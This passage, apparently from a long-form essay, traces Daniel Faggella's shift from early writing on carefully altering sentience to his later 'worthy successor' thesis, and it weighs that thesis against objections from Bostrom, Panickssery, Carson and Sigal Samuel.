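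That stronger version is hard to accept. Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, observes that people don't normally give more consideration to someone with intense joys and sorrows than to someone even-tempered. There may be a threshold above which everyone has full moral status, so that a superhuman would have the same status as a human. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it "suspiciously self-serving" to put humans just above the highest threshold. If people outrank ants because their minds are more sophisticated, they need some reason why a far more sophisticated mind wouldn't outrank them.

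Large numbers of beings raise a similar problem. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider the view that a being deserves concern in proportion to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. There are about 10 million trillion insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity, together they count for as much as 10 trillion humans, more than 1,000 times the present population. Both agree that humanity loses its usual priority if principles like this are right, but one is tempted to accept that result, while the other would rather change the principles.

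None of this shows that anyone should make more minds. Parents' duty to feed their children doesn't oblige them to have another. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong raise the possibility of a duty to create superior beings, "after which we can bow out", without endorsing it. Such a duty would depend partly on whether the new minds' lives would be good or bad, a question Sebo asks in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*. The utility monster may also be a reason to hold back, since people who never create one never have to decide how much of their food to give it.

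### A careful release and a global conversation

Faggella's own advice was about how to decide. In May 2013, he wanted experts to collaborate on a "very careful, very calibrated" roll-out of technologies that alter sentience. In the biography posted with his 2015 talk, he compared the cause to environmentalism and human rights, and said that a well-intended, open-minded and interdisciplinary global conversation would probably give "the best odds of the best future". The comparison is a little odd because human rights campaigners generally knew what they wanted and talked to persuade others, whereas Faggella hoped that talking would help people find out what to want.

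A conversation like this could settle a lot about how fast to move and how to test. Participants might agree, for example, that a mood implant should go only to people with severe depression for its first ten years, while psychologists look for harms its engineers didn't expect. Some of this discussion has since taken place. *Technology and Consciousness* (Rushby and Sanchez, 2018) reports on eight workshops held in summer 2017 to assess whether machines could be conscious and what would follow if they were.

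But people can be "very careful" about different risks. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use fishing as an example. Someone who most fears hurting fish would ban it on suggestive evidence that they feel pain, while someone who most fears harming the people who depend on it would wait for stronger evidence. Likewise, people afraid of creating minds that suffer would forbid conscious machines, while people afraid of losing the benefits would allow them until there was good evidence of suffering.

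It also doesn't specify how much caution is justified. A 1% chance of 500 units of harm is an expected harm of 5 units. Giving up 10 units to avoid it is cautious, but on average loses more than it saves.

Somebody would also have to make the decision when the experts disagreed. Birch proposes panels of 150 to 450 citizens for questions about sentience. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that so many people could all have their say or learn enough of the science, and they expect the citizens to protect human interests. Faggella didn't propose a way to reach a decision or say who would speak for minds that don't exist yet.

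In August 2013, Faggella conceded that there wasn't enough data to answer many of the important questions. Better data would help show whether a machine was conscious, but it couldn't show whether 999 billion happy lives make up for a billion miserable ones.

An open conversation could also end in a refusal to release a technology at all. For conscious machines, it would have to come early. A doctor can switch off an electrode that makes a patient worse, but switching off minds in computers for good may amount to killing them if they have moral weight.

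## How the early ideas compare with the worthy successor thesis

In 2013, Faggella wanted experts to work out together how far people should alter their own minds. By 2024, he thought humanity should hope that something greater comes after it, and should work to make sure that this successor is good.

### The thesis

The phrase "worthy successor" goes back at least to March 15, 2024, when London Futurists released an interview with Faggella titled *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor, with Daniel Faggella*. The interview covered how to judge whether a superintelligence would qualify as one. The hosts, David Wood and Calum Chace, listed his essay *A Worthy Successor* in their notes. The essay's subtitle calls such a successor "the purpose of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at nearly any mental task).

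Faggella had launched The Trajectory eight days earlier. In its first series, he asked guests which futures with AGI they would prefer, and he had recorded one of those interviews in October 2023. The Worthy Successor series began on July 26, 2024. He billed its sixth interview as the last, but by September 2026 he had reached the thirty-fourth, with David Pearce.

In Faggella's written definition, quoted by TechTarget journalists Sutner and Ajao, a worthy successor has "more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value" than all of humanity. The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other three criteria. It doesn't follow if value depends on consciousness, because a machine could outthink and outlast humanity without feeling anything. Faggella seems to know this. In an interview from around the same time, Koetsier's *After AGI with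 Dan Faggella*, he suggested that connecting computers to neurons might help make an AI conscious "in some degree". The definition also doesn't require the successor to be happy.

His statements from 2024 and 2025 add up to roughly this argument:

1. Consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe.
2. Minds greater than human ones could have far richer experiences.
3. Those experiences would count even though the minds weren't human.
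4. Humanity will fade out anyway.
5. A successor worth having won't appear automatically.
6. So humanity should aim to create one and hand the future over to it.

Faggella supported the claim about richer experiences by telling Koetsier that people get "a lot more richness in life than the wiggling amino acid", and that there is presumably as much room above us as below. The comparison is weak evidence that experience keeps getting richer, because an amino acid presumably experiences nothing, so it shows only that experience can begin. Comparing people with mice would be fairer, but people may also suffer in ways that mice can't.

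Faggella said he suspects people must "attenuate", or fade out, because everything before them has. But bacteria are still here, and so are fish, hundreds of millions of years after some of their descendants walked onto land. He also told Sutner and Ajao that humanity would probably fade out soon after AGI arrives. If AGI would cause people to fade out, their fading out can't be a reason to build it. He would need to add that someone will build AGI whatever everyone else decides. He made the same competitive argument about the sleep pill in 2013, though with much less at stake.

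Creating a successor is also different from handing control to it. Faggella pointed out that nobody lets goldfinches set policy on criminal law or sewers, because it would be hard to run a society that way. That is a decent argument for putting the most capable minds in charge, provided they are also kind, but it doesn't justify getting rid of the less capable ones.

### Three ideas he already had

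The early texts contain versions of three of the later ideas:

| Idea | Early text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness is the ground of value | Consciousness is the "bedrock" of moral relevance (abstract of his 2014 TEDx talk) | Consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe (New York talk, September 2025) |
| People may go beyond the human form | "what elements of our biological nature we want to keep or surpass" (August 13, 2013) | Going beyond humanity would be "the great moral good" (Koetsier interview, around spring 2024) |
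| The choice needs coordination | A "very careful, very calibrated" roll-out (May 7, 2013) | "some coordination and forethought to avoid an arms race" (Koetsier interview) |

The idea about consciousness has changed least. But the worthy successor thesis also depends on the claims that more sentience means more value and that there is a reason to create more sentience, and the early texts make neither claim.

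Faggella's early and later writing discuss the human form in similar words but with different attitudes. In August 2013, he called whether to surpass biology "a continuing question". He compared the word "robotic" with the word "ship", which meant something much simpler to the Greeks than it does in an age of space travel. His point was that machines would improve, so becoming more like one might not be so bad. In 2024 he instead compared people with "fish with legs", which places readers at an early stage of evolution rather than among those who benefit from the improvement.

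Coordination has become more political. The August 2013 essay asks only for "the conversations we should be having". By 2024 Faggella had a three-by-three grid, the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix, for sorting people's views. One side of the grid is the future they want:

- **Preservation:** nobody creates anything much beyond present humans.
- **Progression:** people use AI and brain implants, but the future stays human at its core.
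- **Ascension:** intelligence goes as far beyond people as people have gone beyond simpler life.

The other side is whether they want to get there through strict control, through collaboration of the kind that treaties and the United Nations allow, or with no regulation. Faggella told Koetsier that he currently favours ascension through collaboration, but that it may make sense to stay with progression for a while. By Faggella's account, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio favours progression and is open to ascension eventually. So the two could agree on quite a lot of policy for the next decade while disagreeing about its purpose.

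### What changed

In the worthy successor thesis, the successor can be a separate being. Faggella had already imagined consciousness made from circuitry alone in the May 2013 essay, but most of his early examples are about people getting better at things they care about. In August 2013, he wanted an implant that would help him write and see more beauty. In 2024, he described merging with a godlike AI as a "sparkling and lovely vision" but doubted that it was realistic. By then he saw enhancement as a step rather than the goal. He thought brain implants might help create AGI, but he expected people to have little to contribute after that.

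He hoped people would instead get a pleasant retirement. The great intelligence might upload each person's consciousness into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware and simulate a trillion years of bliss there in perhaps six hours of Earth time, or about 46 million years per second. The bliss would last until the intelligence wanted to do something "actually productive" with the hardware.

This remark is strange because, if conscious experience is what matters, a trillion years of extraordinary happiness would be one of the most productive uses of a computer. He must value something besides pleasant experience, and in the same interview he said he wants "potentia", Spinoza's term for a thing's power to act, to blossom into the universe. In 2014 he had asked whether anything matters outside conscious awareness, but by 2024 he thought a happy mind that never did anything new would waste the computer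 it ran on.

The ability to survive, one of his new criteria, still fits the old view, because it matters even to someone who cares only about experience. Suppose humanity produces 1 unit of value a year and lasts a million years, for a total of 1 million. A successor that produces 1,000 units a year but destroys itself after 500 years produces only 500,000. Intelligence is harder to justify this way, because a cleverer mind doesn't necessarily feel more.

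His main question has also changed. The earlier question, "Should we go beyond biology?", can be answered no. The Trajectory's question, "What should be the trajectory of intelligence beyond humanity?", presupposes that intelligence will go beyond humanity. In the notes to a later episode, Faggella's *John Smart*, he says that AGI and merging with machines "are going to radically expand the process of life beyond humanity". The change is less than the wording suggests, because Sentient Potential already leaned toward this view. The matrix also includes preservation as an option, so the earlier question remains open.

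The clearest change is from inquiry to advocacy. In May 2013, Faggella warned against pointing in any one direction as "the answer", but he now calls ascension the great moral good. He still hedges, and told Koetsier that positions on the matrix aren't permanent labels. He also gives his opponents plenty of airtime. The Trajectory has run episodes titled "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor", with the AI researcher Dileep George, and "AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them", with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

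### Whether the shared ideas were his

A sceptic could say, with a lot of evidence, that the three shared ideas show only that Faggella was a transhumanist in 2013, since most transhumanists believed something similar. In 2010 the futurist George Dvorsky attacked "human exceptionalism" and "substrate chauvinism", the prejudice that only minds made of flesh count. The same year, in an essay reprinted as *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that people would probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely" to keep up with machines. Vita-More's *Contested Culture* (2013), published in the autumn, suggested that constant change may be typical of the human species. Sullins's *Transhuman Express* (2013), in the same journal issue, holds that choosing the next steps in human evolution brings strong moral duties.

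Faggella's view that repair leads to enhancement was also familiar. The New Atlantis attributes to transhumanists the idea that technology for repairing an eye puts people on a "very slippery slope" to better-than-normal vision. Faggella called the slope of augmentation "a slippery one" in August 2013.

Suppose there were 100 transhumanist writers in 2013, and 10 of them later wanted AI to succeed humanity. All 10 held the three shared ideas, but so did 81 of the other 90. A writer picked at random would have a 10% chance of being a future successionist, and one picked from the 91 who held the shared ideas would have about an 11% chance. So even if the later view required these ideas, they may have been almost useless for predicting who would adopt it.

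Faggella's emphasis on consciousness might have been somewhat more unusual, since Dvorsky complained in the same talk that everyone was happy to work on AI but not on consciousness. But Dvorsky cared about consciousness too, and a person can care about it without favoring a successor.

### Wanting to be posthuman

Bostrom takes these ideas a long way without wanting anything to replace humanity. His essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" argues that some posthuman lives would be very worthwhile and that becoming posthuman could be very good for human beings. In a passage quoted in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, he asks the reader to imagine having "just celebrated your 170th birthday", feeling stronger than ever, and having invented entirely new art forms.

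The posthuman in Bostrom's story is "you". He is describing something a person might want for their own future, as they might want to become a great pianist. That is very different from wanting another being to take over.

Bostrom's wider account of transhumanism is consistent with this. His list of the humanist values that transhumanism adopts, as quoted by Allen Porter, includes democracy and "concern for our fellow human beings". Bostrom was also the first guest in the Worthy Successor series, in the episode "AGI That Saves Room for Us". Someone can agree with Faggella that posthuman lives could be far better than ours and conclude that as many people as possible should get to live one.

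Faggella could answer that the difference won't last. If Bostrom's 170-year-old keeps upgrading for another million years, there may be nothing left of the original person, and it's not obvious why that is better than being replaced. Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, thinks it still matters how our successors come about. She has no objection to descendants as different from us as we are from chimps. But she would see it as a different kind of process if chimps had raised llamas for meat, and the llamas had become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimps and taken over the planet, even if the llamas ran things better.

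The example is disturbing largely because of the sterilisation, which would be wrong whoever came next. If the chimps had chosen to have fewer children, the story would be less disturbing and closer to the "nice way of bowing out" that Faggella hopes for. Panickssery also accepts that if human extinction were nearly certain, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor, but she rejects choosing one because it would be better than us. Faggella's thesis doesn't separate these two reasons. Much of its appeal comes from the thought that humanity will end regardless, but if ascension is the great moral good, people would have a reason to want a successor even if humanity could survive.

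### The humanist objection

In September 2025, Faggella organised an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. Some guests wanted to merge with AI. A researcher from a major AI company was content for humans not to survive, reasoning that AI had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

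Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed with the premise of the event. He wanted AI to help people flourish, and said there was an option "where AI is just a tool for us". Faggella called him brave and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". In this gracious reply, Faggella conceded that the public is on Carson's side but offered no argument.

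Carson's option is compatible with the early premise that consciousness is what matters, but the premise limits what he can do with it. A conscious AI would have some moral weight, so treating it as just a tool would be hard to defend. Carson therefore needs AI that stays unconscious, or rules about how to treat AI that becomes conscious. Either could have come out of the careful roll-out Faggella asked for in 2013. Carson does reject the later claim that machines should go beyond people and take over from them.

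Samuel's own, more basic objection is that value is always value to someone, so there is no cosmic viewpoint from which a successor could be worth more than humanity. In her view, people are valuable to themselves and each other, and they needn't give that up because something else might be judged more valuable.

A successor could be someone too, though, and if it enjoyed its life, that life would be valuable to it. Samuel's argument therefore allows for posthuman value, unlike the view of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who according to Faggella thinks such value wouldn't count because it isn't human. Her argument does cast doubt on the step from "this would be valuable to them" to "we should make way for it". The early texts never took that step, so this part of the objection doesn't apply to them.

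The early ideas are also mostly compatible with Samuel's view of human nature. She doesn't want to keep the species exactly as it is. She points out that farming changed the shape of our jaws, and she thinks humanism needs a better account of which changes to accept. In August 2013, Faggella asked which parts of human biology to keep, a question that could help in developing such an account.

Faggella's main reply, in his talk at the symposium, was that people could either tie their moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". He compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and said that if AI can carry the flame much further, perhaps we should let it.

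The point about chromosomes is a good answer to anyone who thinks human DNA is what makes a life matter, but a weak one to Samuel, who can value people for their friendships and plans regardless of their chromosomes. The torch is a worse comparison. Lighting a second torch doesn't put out the first, so the image supports making new minds but not giving up the old ones. A person also isn't just a container for consciousness that could be moved elsewhere. When someone dies, their experience ends, even if many other minds are having wonderful experiences.

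He also has an explanation for why so few people agree with him. He told Koetsier that many AI experts in business avoid thinking about what comes after humanity because they want to believe their children will still be enjoying the family lake house in 25 years. Bengio gave this some support when he told Faggella that he had once resisted the idea that his life's work might help end humanity. In 2013, Faggella similarly blamed his critics' resistance on robot movies. Both explanations may be true of many people, but neither shows that those people are wrong to think humanity shouldn't hand over the future.

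The objection does apply to Faggella's early hopes for coordination. Samuel worries about who will decide, because several of the technology leaders drawn to successionism also want to escape the control of democratic governments. In 2015 Faggella wanted a global conversation about changing the human mind. Anyone can listen to The Trajectory, but Samuel could attend the symposium only if she agreed not to name the people she quoted, except the keynote speakers.
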